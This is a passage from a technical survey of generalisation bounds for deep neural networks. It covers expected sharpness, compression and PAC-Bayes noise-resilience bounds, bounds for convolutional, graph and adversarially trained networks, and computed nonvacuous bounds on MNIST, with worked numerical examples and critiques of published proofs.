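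Other recent work builds the invariance into the definition of sharpness. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, make the noise on each weight proportional to that weight. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, measure how unevenly the curvature of the loss is spread over the directions in one layer. Rescaling the layer multiplies all these curvatures by the same factor, which cancels. For the same reason, a minimum a hundred times more curved in every direction gets the same score. The measure in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) is invariant when computed with the true Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the network's predictions change with each weight. The experiments use a diagonal estimate, which makes the invariance only approximate.

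### Expected sharpness and what it explains

Neyshabur and his co-authors average over Gaussian perturbations of the weights instead of taking the worst one. The average rise in training error is called the expected sharpness. The PAC-Bayes bound adds it to the training error of f_w and the KL penalty.

Because the constants in this bound are loose, they do not look for the σ that minimises it. Instead, they vary the noise and plot expected sharpness against the KL divergence. Each network gives a curve, and a lower curve should mean better generalisation.

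They tested this on VGG convolutional networks trained to zero error on subsets of CIFAR-10. Keskar's sharpness ranked the networks incorrectly on the smaller subsets, where those trained on random labels were less sharp than those trained on true labels. The curves gave the correct ranking. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels had the larger norm, and their curves rose faster as the number of examples grew.

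In another test, networks were trained on the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones. Every network reached zero error on the 10,000 images, but test error rose with the number of random labels fitted. Norms and the joint curves followed this increase, but sharpness alone followed it poorly.

Network width was the case the measures could not explain. In the MNIST width experiment described earlier, their curves fell along with the test error only up to 128 hidden units.

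The paper also proves that a network's expected sharpness is small under three conditions on the training data. Consecutive layers must not nearly cancel each other, the property Neyshabur checked on the ten-layer MNIST network. Only a few units can have inputs close to zero, where a small perturbation would switch them on or off. No unit can have much larger incoming weights than the rest of its layer. The second and third conditions also held on that network, with constants of at most 5 and 3 respectively.

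The resulting bound has no product of norms, and its dependence on depth is linear. However, once the noise is matched to the layers, its penalty is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{\mu^4\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{n}{m}}$$

where n is the number of weights, σ is now a relative noise level and μ is about 1/4. For the ten-layer network, with 10 million weights and 60,000 examples, this is over 2,000 even at σ = 1. The bound also covers only the randomised network.

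### Compressing a stable network

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, use stability in a different way. If a network tolerates noise, one can replace its weights by a coarser description, and the error this introduces acts like noise. Suppose a network g has q parameters, each with at most r possible values, and its scores are within γ of those of the trained network f on every training example. Then with high probability

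$$L_0(g)\le\hat L_\gamma(f)+\mathcal O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r}{m}}\Big)$$

The proof applies the finite-class argument from the start of this report, because there are only r^q possible networks g. The description may also use any information fixed before training, such as the initial weights.

This gives a short proof of Theorem 1. A weight matrix W_i with stable rank s_i has at most s_i/ε² stretching factors above ε‖W_i‖₂. Dropping the others changes the matrix by at most ε‖W_i‖₂ in spectral norm. By the perturbation bound, ε = γ/(3dBΛ) keeps the total change in the output below γ. A matrix of rank r needs about 2hr numbers, so the compressed network has about

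$$18\,\frac{B^2}{\gamma^2}\,\Lambda^2d^2hR$$

parameters, which is the C of Theorem 1 up to a constant. Here the scores stay close on every possible input, so the guarantee passes from g back to f.

Arora and colleagues measure how noise travels through the trained network. For a matrix W and an input x, they compare the average squared length of the output that Gaussian noise produces with the squared length of Wx. When each coordinate of the noise has standard deviation |x|, the ratio is ‖W‖_F²|x|²/|Wx|². For the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the ratio is 50/45 ≈ 1.1 if x points along (1, 1), the direction that the matrix stretches most, and 50/5 = 10 if x points along (1, −1). The ratio is never below the stable rank. A trained layer whose inputs line up with its strongest directions therefore damps the noise relative to the signal. When Arora and colleagues injected noise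 with 10% of the signal's length into one layer of a VGG-19 network, the noise shrank rapidly relative to the signal in the layers above.

Their bound has the form of those in the previous section, with

$$C=c^2d^2\,\frac{\max_x|f(x)|^2}{\gamma^2}\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}$$

where the maximum runs over the training inputs. The layer cushion μ_i is the smallest value of |W_ix|/(‖W_i‖_F|x|) over the inputs x that layer i receives, so 1/μ_i² is the noise ratio at its worst training example. The interlayer cushion μ_{i→} is the same quantity for all the later layers together, capped at 1/√h, and c limits how much a ReLU may shorten the signal. The theorem also requires the network to respond almost linearly to noise of the size that compression produces.

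Since 1/μ_i² is at least the stable rank of layer i and 1/μ_{i→}² is at least h, this C cannot fall below Theorem 1's C with BΛ replaced by the actual output length. Any gain must therefore come from that replacement. On a VGG-19 network with 92.45% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best earlier norm-based value was about 10¹⁵, far more than the number of parameters, and the new one was orders of magnitude smaller.

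| Layer of VGG-19 | Effective parameters | Actual parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,645 | 1,728 |
| 4 | 644,654 | 147,456 |
| 6 | 3,457,882 | 589,824 |
| 12 | 22,735 | 2,359,296 |
| 18 | 5,052 | 262,144 |

The later layers compress to 1–3% of their size, while some early ones do not compress at all. These counts leave out constants, logarithms, the factor d² and the ratio of output length to margin. Even so, layers 4 and 6 alone add over 4 million to the total, against 50,000 training images, so the penalty is at least 9. The measure is more useful for comparisons. An AlexNet (an older image network) trained on true labels had larger layer cushions than one trained on shuffled labels. The bound also kept improving after the training error reached zero, as the test error did.

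However, the theorem guarantees a low error for g, not for f. The two networks agree on the training examples, but f could still differ from g on new inputs. To extend the guarantee to f, Arora and colleagues suggest proving that if f has the stability properties on the training data, it also has them elsewhere, but they leave this to future work.

### Stability at one input or at all inputs

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, prove such a result for the PAC-Bayes approach, which bounds the error of the trained network itself. They first weaken the stability requirement. The margin lemma of 2018 needs at least half of all noise draws to be harmless on every input at once. Nagarajan and Kolter fix an input x and call the network stable at x if at most a fraction 1/√m of the draws changes its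 margin at x by more than γ/2, so different draws may be harmful at different inputs.

For a linear classifier, the earlier example showed that this change removes the number of weights from the tolerable noise. In a deep network it removes the product of spectral norms. With x fixed, layer j receives a fixed vector f^{j−1}(x), and the noise matrix U_j turns it into a vector of independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ|f^{j−1}(x)|. If the noise switches no unit on or off, the later layers act on this vector as one matrix, the Jacobian J_{d/j}(x). It is the product of the later weight matrices with the columns of inactive units set to zero. The noise in layer j then moves a single score by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation

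$$\sigma\cdot|f^{\,j-1}(x)|\cdot|\text{row of }J_{d/j}(x)|$$

One can compute both lengths for the trained network. A requirement on all inputs must also cover the worst-case alignment described earlier, which only the spectral norms bound.

Let μ̂ be the fraction of training examples at which the network is not stable, and μ the probability that a new example is of this kind. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

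$$L_0(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+\hat\mu+\mu+2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt{m-1}}$$

The proof counts every unstable example as an error, which adds the terms μ̂ and μ to the bound. If f_w misclassifies a stable example, at least a fraction 1 − 1/√m of the noisy copies of f_w have a margin below γ/2 on that example. The error of f_w on stable examples is therefore at most slightly more than the average margin loss of the copies, which the PAC-Bayes theorem bounds. The same comparison on the training set relates the copies' margin loss to that of f_w. The 2018 lemma allows half of the noise draws to be harmful, and lowering this fraction to 1/√m adds only a logarithmic factor because Gaussian tails fall quickly.

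### From training data to test data, layer by layer

One can measure μ̂ but not μ, and assuming that μ is small would assume part of the conclusion. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore choose conditions that imply stability, check them on the training data, and prove that the conditions also hold for most new inputs. The conditions constrain four quantities for each layer i. A unit's pre-activation is its value before the ReLU, and J_{i/j} is the Jacobian from layer j to layer i.

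| Quantity at input x | On every training input | On most new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the output of layer i | at most α_i | at most 2α_i |
| Size of each pre-activation in layer i | at least g_i | at least g_i/2 |
| Length of each row of J_{i/j} | at most ζ_{i/j} | at most 2ζ_{i/j} |
| Spectral norm of J_{i/j} | at most ψ_{i/j} | at most 2ψ_{i/j} |

The argument proceeds layer by layer from the input. Suppose a new input satisfies the conditions in the right-hand column for all layers below layer i. The chosen σ is small enough that the noise usually moves each pre-activation in those layers by at most g/4, where g is that layer's limit, so none of them changes sign. The lower layers then act linearly on the noise, and the Gaussian calculation limits how far the noise moves the quantities in layer i. The network is thus stable at this input with respect to the conditions on layer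 i.

The theorem with μ̂ and μ also holds when these quantities replace the margin. Every training example meets the condition on layer i, so the probability that a new example fails the weaker condition without having failed one in a lower layer is at most one PAC-Bayes penalty. The first layer has no earlier conditions to fail. The argument then moves up one group of conditions at a time, with at most four groups per layer, so the total at the output margin is at most about 4d penalties.

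### The bound for ReLU networks

With the prior centred at the initial weights w⁰, the result is

$$L_0(f_w)\le\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+\tilde{\mathcal O}\left(d\,\sqrt{\frac{|w-w^0|^2}{\sigma^2m}}\right),\qquad \frac1\sigma=\tilde{\mathcal O}\Big(\sqrt h\,\max\{B_{\text{out}},B_{\text{pre}},B_{\text{len}},B_{\text{row}},B_{\text{spec}}\}\Big)$$

where the tilde hides logarithms. The factor d comes from the chain of penalties. Each of the five terms divides the effect of the noise on one quantity by the change that the proof allows in it, and the largest of them determines σ.

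| Term | What the noise must leave almost unchanged | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B_out | Margin of the network | $\frac{1}{\sqrt h\,\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\zeta_{d/j}\,\alpha_{j-1}$ |
| B_pre | Signs of the pre-activations | $\max_i\frac{1}{\sqrt h\,g_i}\sum_{j\le i}\zeta_{i/j}\,\alpha_{j-1}$ |
| B_len | Lengths of the layer outputs | $\max_i\frac{1}{\alpha_i}\sum_{j\le i}\zeta_{i/j}\,\alpha_{j-1}$ |
| B_row | Rows of the Jacobians | $\max_{j<i}\frac{1}{\zeta_{i/j}}\big(\zeta_{i-1/j}+\lVert W_i\rVert_{2,\infty}\sum_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\psi_{i-1/k}\,\zeta_{k-1/j}\big)$ |
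| B_spec | Spectral norms of the Jacobians | $\max_{j<i}\frac{1}{\psi_{i/j}}\big(\psi_{i-1/j}+\lVert W_i\rVert_2\sum_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\psi_{i-1/k}\,\psi_{k-1/j}\big)$ |

The index i runs over the hidden layers, α₀ is the length of the longest training input, and ‖W‖_{2,∞} is the length of the longest row of W.

The sum in B_out replaces the product of norms. A Jacobian row is never longer than the product of the later spectral norms, and a layer's output is never longer than B times the product of the earlier ones. So the sum is at most BΛ·Σ1/‖W_j‖₂, the corresponding expression in the perturbation bound. In practice the sum is much smaller. In a network with 11 layers of 1,280 units, the spectral norms limit the length of the tenth layer's output to about 10,000, but the observed lengths were at least 100 times smaller.

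The constants α, g, ζ and ψ have to be fixed before training, so the proof needs a grid over their values. A similar grid added almost nothing to the bound in Theorem 1, but here a 28-layer network has about 800 such constants. Even with two grid values for each, the union bound adds about 560 to the logarithm in every penalty. With m = 4,096 training examples, as in the experiments below, each of up to 113 penalties is then at least 0.74. Nagarajan and Kolter correctly call this increase harmless for large m, but at m = 4,096 it makes the bound vacuous.

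### Growth with depth on MNIST

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks of width 40 on 4,096 MNIST images until 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. They compared how the bounds grow with depth, leaving out the number of examples and some logarithms, so the values show only relative size. The terms of their bound other than B_pre lay between 1 and 100. The corresponding term of Theorem 1, which contains a product of spectral norms, reached 10³ to 10⁵.

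The new bound grew with depth d as 1.57^d, while Theorem 1 and the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues grew as 2.15^d. All three measured weights from their initial values to make the comparison fair. At small depths the new bound was orders of magnitude larger than the other two, but its ratio to them fell by a factor of 1.37 with each added layer, or about 540 over twenty layers, and at d = 28 it was the smallest of the three.

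This crossover needs two qualifications. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent was unstable at 28 layers, so networks of that depth were trained using Adam with a very small learning rate, and training stopped at 95% accuracy on the training set. The comparison at d = 28 therefore uses networks trained differently from those that produced the growth rates. Also, removing the product of spectral norms from the formula slowed the measured growth with depth, but the new rate of 1.57^d is still exponential and reaches about 300,000 at 28 layers.

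### The smallest pre-activation

B_pre makes the bound so large at small depth. It is inversely proportional to the smallest absolute pre-activation across all units and training examples. A network with 27 hidden layers of 40 units has about 4.4 million pre-activations on 4,096 images. If their typical size is 1 and they are roughly Gaussian, the smallest will be about 3 × 10⁻⁷. For networks of width 1,280, the smallest value rounded to zero, so B_pre was undefined.

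The same estimate implies that the bound gets worse with more data. The smallest pre-activation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, so 1/σ grows like m, while the bound divides 1/σ by only √m. Nagarajan and Kolter also discuss bounds that increase with training set size in their separate paper on uniform convergence.

Very few units make B_pre large. When Nagarajan and Kolter ignored the 5% of training examples with the smallest pre-activations, B_pre fell to about 10⁴. When they ignored the smaller half of the units in each layer, separately for each input, it fell to about 100, similar to the other terms. With the 5% of examples ignored, the bound was lower than all the other bounds at larger depths, and it might become competitive at depths as small as 8.

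Neither version is a valid bound. The noise can switch ignored units on or off, and the linear calculation then no longer applies to them. Leaving out examples would add the 5% again at every later step of the layer-by-layer proof, so twenty steps would add 100%, the maximum possible error rate. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, can drop a fraction of outliers from their conditions and add that fraction to the bound only once. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, still listed the dependence on pre-activations as an open limitation in 2021.

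### Bounds that allow units to switch

*Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (2019) uses Rademacher complexity to prove a similar bound for ReLU networks. That bound also grows with the inverse of the smallest pre-activation, so this dependence is not specific to PAC-Bayes.

*Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2019) removes it by changing the definition of the margin. The all-layer margin m(x, y) is the size of the smallest set of perturbations, applied to all layers at once, that makes the network misclassify x. Each layer's perturbation is measured relative to the length of that layer's input. In the earlier example of three layers with one weight of 2 each, such a perturbation is equivalent to changing the weight. The smallest change that brings the output of 8 down to the other class's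 score of 0 sets one weight to 0, so the all-layer margin is 2.

A unit may now switch on or off during the perturbation, as long as the prediction survives. For networks with no training errors, and with C_i as a measure of the size of layer i's weights, their bound is

$$L_0(f)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sum_iC_i}{\sqrt m}\,\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{(x,y)}\frac{1}{m(x,y)^2}}$$

up to logarithms and a smaller term. The proof rests on one observation. If one replaces layer i by another layer whose output differs by at most ε_i times the length of its input, that difference is itself a perturbation of size ε_i. The all-layer margin therefore changes by at most √(Σε_i²), and covering the whole network reduces to covering each layer separately, with no spectral norms to multiply. The bound also averages over the examples, so a single fragile example among thousands has a limited effect, whereas in Nagarajan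 and Kolter's theorem the worst example sets σ for all of them.

The all-layer margin bound applies to the original network and has no pre-activation term, which the PAC-Bayes route had not achieved. The margin is still difficult to compute, because finding the smallest harmful perturbation of a deep network is a hard optimisation problem. A search that stops early overestimates the margin, which makes the bound too small to be valid. Wei and Ma therefore also derive lower bounds on the margin from Jacobians, layer lengths and the output margin. Training a network to increase the margin does not require a guaranteed lower bound, and it improved the test accuracy of wide residual networks on CIFAR images.

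A more recent PAC-Bayes result avoids both the norms and the pre-activations by assuming stability outright. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the 2018 margin lemma with a prior centred at the initial weights. It supposes that, for every network within distance ρ of those weights, changes of spectral norm up to τ in each layer move the scores by less than γ/4. The bound on the test error is then

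$$\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\Big(\frac{\rho^2\,h\ln(4dh)}{\tau^2}+\ln\frac{6m}{\delta}\Big)}$$

The assumption behind this formula is strong. With three layers of width 1,000 and 60,000 examples, the penalty is below 1 only if τ is at least 1.6ρ. Training changes each layer by at most ρ, so the assumption would also cover that change. The trained network's scores would then lie within γ/4 of those of the random network it started from, and a low margin loss would require the random network to classify the data well already. At this width, the bound therefore cannot be informative about a network that has learned anything. A weaker assumption, about typical noise at each input separately, would avoid this problem because the change that training makes is far from typical noise.

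## Fitting the noise to the network's architecture

Theorem 1 adds noise of the same size σ to every weight, so the most sensitive weights limit σ. A smaller σ increases every weight's contribution to the KL divergence |w|²/(2σ²). Giving each layer its own σ helped a little. Yi and colleagues go further and vary the noise between individual weights and directions, according to how strongly each one affects the output.

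### Choosing the noise for a given sensitivity

Let the noise vector u have covariance σ²R. The diagonal of R sets the relative variance of each weight's noise, and the off-diagonal entries set the correlations. The prior is still a Gaussian centred at zero with variance σ² in every weight.

The method needs a sensitivity matrix A with

$$\big|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\big|_\infty\le|Au|_2\qquad\text{for every input }x$$

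This inequality replaces the perturbation bound. The average of |Au|² is σ²·Tr(ARAᵀ), where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A tail inequality for Gaussian vectors shows that |Au|² is below 4.05 times this average for at least half of all draws of u. Markov's inequality, which uses only the average, gives a factor of 2. The margin lemma allows a change of γ/4, so σ² can be γ²/(64.8·Tr(ARAᵀ)).

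For n weights, the KL divergence between the two Gaussians is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{|w|^2}{\sigma^2}+\mathrm{Tr}(R)-\ln\det R-n\Big)$$

With the value of σ² above, the first term in the bracket becomes c·Tr(ARAᵀ), where c = 64.8|w|²/γ². Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

$$R=(I+cA^{\top}A)^{-1},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\tfrac12\ln\det(I+cA^{\top}A)$$

With equal noise (R = I), the KL divergence is ½c·Tr(AᵀA). If a₁, …, a_n are the singular values of A, direction i contributes ½ca_i² to this divergence, compared with ½ln(1 + ca_i²) under the fitted noise. R may depend on the trained weights because it appears only in the posterior, but σ also appears in the prior, so it must be chosen from a grid.

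### Two weights of unequal sensitivity

Suppose a classifier gives one class the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the other a fixed score of 0. All inputs lie in the ellipse (x₁/10)² + (x₂/0.1)² ≤ 1, so the first coordinate ranges up to 10 and the second up to 0.1. The largest change in score that noise (u₁, u₂) in the weights can cause is √((10u₁)² + (0.1u₂)²), so A is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1. If both weights are 1 and γ = 4, c is about 8.1.

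| Choice of distributions | Noise on w₁ | Noise on w₂ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise, prior of the same width | 0.050 | 0.050 | 405 |
| Equal noise, wider prior | 0.050 | 0.050 | 6.0 |
| Fitted noise | 0.048 | 1.31 | 3.4 |

Fitting the noise barely changes the amount on the sensitive weight and gives the other weight 26 times more. But most of the saving comes from the wider prior, which already gave the largest improvement to Theorem 1. When A is a multiple of the identity, the formula for fitted noise is the same as the earlier one for a wider prior.

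Fitting the noise matters more when many weights are insensitive. If we add 998 weights, all close to zero and as insensitive as w₂, the three KL divergences become 446, 319 and 42.

### Dense and residual layers

For an ordinary dense network, Yi and colleagues choose A so that |Au| is at least the perturbation bound. In layer l it is the identity matrix times

$$e\sqrt d\,B\prod_{i\ne l}\|W_i\|_2$$

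This choice makes every weight within a layer equally sensitive, so R can adapt only to differences between layers. The resulting bound has h² where Theorem 1 has h ln(dh), which is an improvement only if dh exceeds e^h. At width 10 that requires more than 2,200 layers, so the advantage Yi and colleagues describe for deep networks exists only for extremely narrow ones.

The published theorems also lose the benefit of fitted noise. To keep the formula simple, the proofs replace Tr(ARAᵀ) with the larger Tr(AAᵀ) when choosing σ. This gives the same σ as equal noise, and shrinking the noise afterwards can only increase the KL divergence. For the earlier example of three 1,000 by 1,000 matrices with spectral norm 2, the proof's σ gives a KL divergence of about 8 × 10¹⁴, compared with 3.6 × 10¹² for Theorem 1. Keeping the logarithm and using a fine grid reduces it to 2.7 × 10⁷, but this is still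 about twice what the wider prior achieved with the 2018 approach, and the bound remains vacuous.

A residual layer adds its input to its output, so it can stretch a vector by a factor of up to t_i = ‖W_i‖₂ + 1. This t_i replaces ‖W_i‖₂ in both the sensitivity matrix and the bound, where C = (B²/γ²) · d²h² · (∏_i t_i²) · (Σ_i ‖W_i‖_F²/t_i²).

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, had already used equal noise to obtain the same expression, with h ln(dh) in place of h². The product grows exponentially with depth, although Yi and colleagues write that the identity connections prevent this. With ten layers of spectral norm 1, it is about a million, compared with 1 for a plain network.

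The residual proof has a gap as well. It uses one β for all layers, which relies on the rescaling step from Theorem 1, but that rescaling can change a residual network's output. For example, in a network with two single-unit layers of weight 1 and a skip connection around the second, the input 1 gives 1 and then 1 + 1 = 2. Doubling the first weight and halving the second gives 2 and then 1 + 2 = 3. A separate grid for each layer's norm would close the gap. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, use a similar approach for smooth activation functions that do not permit rescaling. They assume that the spectral norms lie within a factor M of their geometric mean, and their bound gains a term of about d·ln(dm·ln M), which is small compared with the other terms.

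### The low-rank case

The largest claimed gain comes from a low-rank sensitivity matrix. A network with K classes has only K outputs, so to first order only K directions in a layer's weight space affect the output at a given input. Yi and colleagues let A act on those K directions alone and replace h² by K in the bound, which would make it far smaller than the bound in Theorem 1. Their proof does not establish this smaller bound, because the matrix fails the required inequality in two ways.

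First, the K directions depend on the input. Take the linear classifier w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with K = 1. At the input (1, 0) only w₁ affects the score, so A gives w₂ zero weight. Noise in w₂ alone gives |Au| = 0, although it changes the score at the input (0, 1). Even if all later layers acted linearly, a matrix that covers every input would need up to hK directions per layer. With ten classes, three layers and width 1,000, hK is 10,000 and h ln(dh) is about 8,000, so there is no longer an advantage over Theorem 1.

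The second problem is that the proof drops the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion. In the earlier network of three layers with one weight of 2 each, adding 0.1 to every weight moved the output by 1.261, but the low-rank matrix gives |Au| = 1.2, which is too small. The diagonal version avoids this because its factor of e covers the higher-order terms.

The theorem could still be true, but it needs a different proof for deep networks. For a linear classifier, its formula agrees with the dimension-free bound that other methods prove.

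### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of its input. Its matrix therefore contains many copies of the filter's weights and is zero elsewhere. For a single filter of k weights on a signal of length h, the matrix is circulant if the filter wraps around at the edges and Toeplitz if it does not.

Yi and colleagues handle the circulant case in the frequency domain, where the Fourier transform turns each weight matrix into a diagonal one. To get a network of diagonal matrices, they move the transform past the ReLU and treat this as an approximation, but the two operations do not commute, even approximately. For example, the signal (1, −1) contains a single frequency, with amplitude √2. Applying ReLU to its frequency representation (0, √2) changes nothing, while applying ReLU to the signal itself gives (1, 0), which contains both frequencies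 in equal amounts. This proof also relies on the first-order expansion. Its formula uses a normalised Fourier transform, which makes each layer's spectral norm too small by a factor of √h. For a filter that copies its input, the true norm is 1, but the formula gives 1/√h.

The proof for the Toeplitz case uses the full perturbation bound, so the inequality holds for all inputs and for noise of finite size. But each filter weight appears about h times in the matrix, so noise u on the filter produces a noise matrix with squared Frobenius norm of about h|u|². The proof seems to leave out this factor of h. If it is restored and the spectral norms are equal, the bound contains d²k where Theorem 1 has d²h ln(dh). For a filter of 9 weights, a signal of length 1,000 and ten layers, d²k is still about 1,000 times smaller.

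Pitas and colleagues had found a way to benefit from convolution in 2018 without a sensitivity matrix. They extended their sharper estimate of the noise from dense layers to filters. For filters of q by q weights, with a input channels, b output channels and feature maps of N by N positions, equal noise on the filter weights has a spectral norm of at most about

$$\sigma q\big(\sqrt a+\sqrt b+\sqrt{2\ln(4N^2d)}\big)$$

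The size of the feature map affects the limit on the noise's spectral norm only through a logarithm. In a ten-layer network with 3 by 3 filters, 64 channels and 32 by 32 maps, the limit is about 62σ, compared with about 514σ for a dense layer of the same width (65,536 units). The convolutional layer can therefore use a σ eight times larger, which reduces the KL divergence by a factor of about 70.

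They were surprised that their bound had the same order of magnitude with and without weight sharing. Their noise estimate is the same in both cases, but their KL divergence contains the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix, which counts every copy of a shared weight. A prior over filter weights needs to count each weight only once, which lowers the KL divergence by a further factor of up to N², about 1,000 for 32 by 32 maps. For single-channel networks, the two reductions together give the published Toeplitz bound up to a logarithm. The value of that bound was therefore about right despite the missing factor in its proof, and equal noise is enough to reach it.

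Pitas and colleagues used their formula to calculate C for common architectures, and got about 10⁴ for LeNet-5 and 10⁵ for AlexNet and VGG-16. They assumed that every layer has spectral norm 1, which they call a strong assumption. The gain was small for LeNet-5, whose filters are large compared with its feature maps. Yi and colleagues do not report numerical values of their bounds for any actual network.

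### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies graphs, such as molecules or social networks, whose nodes each carry a vector of features. In a graph convolutional network, each layer replaces a node's vector with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by a weight matrix and applies ReLU. The last layer averages over the nodes. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks* (Liao, Urtasun and Zemel, 2020) adapted both lemmas to this setting.

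The state of the network is now a matrix with one row per node, and the 2018 argument does not carry over directly because ReLU can increase a matrix's spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has spectral norm 1.41, and setting its negative entry to zero raises the norm to 1.62. Liao and colleagues therefore track the length of the longest row instead. If D is one more than the largest number of neighbours of any node, the weighted sum can lengthen the longest row by a factor of up to √D. Over d − 1 such layers, the perturbation bound gains a factor of D^{(d−1)/2}, and the C of Theorem 1 gains a factor of D^{d−1}. For graphs without edges, D = 1 and the bound reduces to Theorem 1. In COLLAB, a collection of social networks, one node has 491 neighbours, so the penalty for a four-layer network grows by a factor of about 11,000.

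This factor is avoidable for graph convolutional networks. ReLU never increases the Frobenius norm of the whole state, and the matrix that forms the weighted sums has a largest eigenvalue of 1. With n nodes, the initial state has Frobenius norm at most B√n, and the final average divides by √n. Tracking the Frobenius norm through the layers therefore gives the original perturbation bound, with no dependence on D. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) still presents the bounds of Liao and colleagues in terms of the maximum degree.

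Message-passing networks, the other kind Liao and colleagues studied, reuse the same weights at every step and may use bounded activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, so their layers cannot be rescaled. Instead, they take the larger of two quantities computed from the weights. The first is the inverse of the smallest spectral norm, which ensures that the noise is small compared with every layer, and the second measures the network's overall sensitivity. A grid over this single number covers all possible weights, but a network with one very small weight matrix gets a large bound.

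They computed this bound, including its constants, on four real and six synthetic graph datasets. It was usually smaller than an earlier bound based on Rademacher complexity, especially for graphs with high degrees, but both bounds were far above 1.

### Inputs that an attacker may change

An adversarial attack changes an input by at most a small distance ε to make the network misclassify it. The robust error is the fraction of examples that the network misclassifies under some such change. Networks trained to resist attacks often have a much higher robust error on test data than on training data, by up to 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

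The perturbation bound compares two networks on the same input, but here noise in the weights also changes the attacker's best move. Farnia and colleagues bounded this second change for three specific attacks. The simplest moves the input a distance ε along the gradient of the loss. Its direction can swing sharply when the gradient is small, so they assume that the gradient's length is at least some η > 0 near every input. They also assume smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. The noise's effect on the output then grows by the factor

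$$1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2$$

For three layers, each with spectral norm 2, and ε = η, this is 1 + 8 × 14 = 113, and C grows by a factor of 113².

Xiao and colleagues removed the factor and both assumptions by tracking the margin instead of the attacked input. The robust margin is the smallest margin at any point within distance ε of x. Suppose it is 3 for the trained network and 2.2 for a noisy copy, which reaches its minimum at a point p. The trained network's margin at p is at least 3, so the noise has lowered the margin at p by at least 0.8. The same argument works with the two networks exchanged. So noise changes the robust margin by no more than it changes the ordinary margin at some input of length at most B + ε.

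The margin lemma needs a small adjustment. Its condition now applies to the smallest value that the difference between any two scores takes near x, and limits the change in that value to γ/2. The rest of the proof is unchanged and gives Theorem 1 with B + ε in place of B. This bound covers every attack within distance ε. The same argument works for other sets of allowed input changes, as long as the changed inputs have bounded length. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) addresses attacks on graph networks.

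Farnia and colleagues used attacks with 5% of the average input length. If all inputs have about the same length, such an attack raises the penalty by only 5%, which cannot account for the much larger robust gap. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the weights explain the difference. They found that adversarial training led to a much larger product of spectral norms and sum of stable ranks in VGG networks. But their bounds exceed 10⁹ on CIFAR-10, so they give no useful guarantee, and the evidence is only a correlation between the gap and a complexity measure.

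Limiting the spectral norms during training helps in practice. Farnia and colleagues compared test accuracy with and without a cap on every layer's norm in 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method, and the cap improved accuracy in almost all of them. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 against the gradient attack, accuracy rose from 54% to 63%.

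## Other ways to certify a fixed network, and the numbers they reach

Lei and Xie's bound, for a single hidden layer, is the only norm-based one that has bounded the error rate below 1 for a trained network with fixed weights. Methods that avoid the product of spectral norms give useful bounds for deeper networks, but many of them certify a modified version of the trained network, such as a randomised network, one noisy copy or a compressed version.

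### Optimising the noise

The benchmark is a bound for randomised networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, started from weights that ordinary training had found and then ran gradient descent on the PAC-Bayes bound itself. Each weight had its own noise variance, which the optimiser could adjust along with the weight. They centred the prior at the random initial weights and chose its variance from a grid. They also kept the theorem in its sharpest form. If q is the randomised network's training error and p its test error, then

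$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac m\delta}{m-1}$$

and the bound is the largest p that satisfies this inequality.

The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. A network with one hidden layer of 600 units had a test error of 1.8% after ordinary training. Its optimised randomised version had a training error of 2.8%, a test error of 3.4% and a KL divergence of 5,144. With the grid, the right side is about 0.094, which gives a bound of 16.1%. For the same KL divergence, the simplified form of the theorem that Neyshabur and colleagues use would give a bound of 89%.

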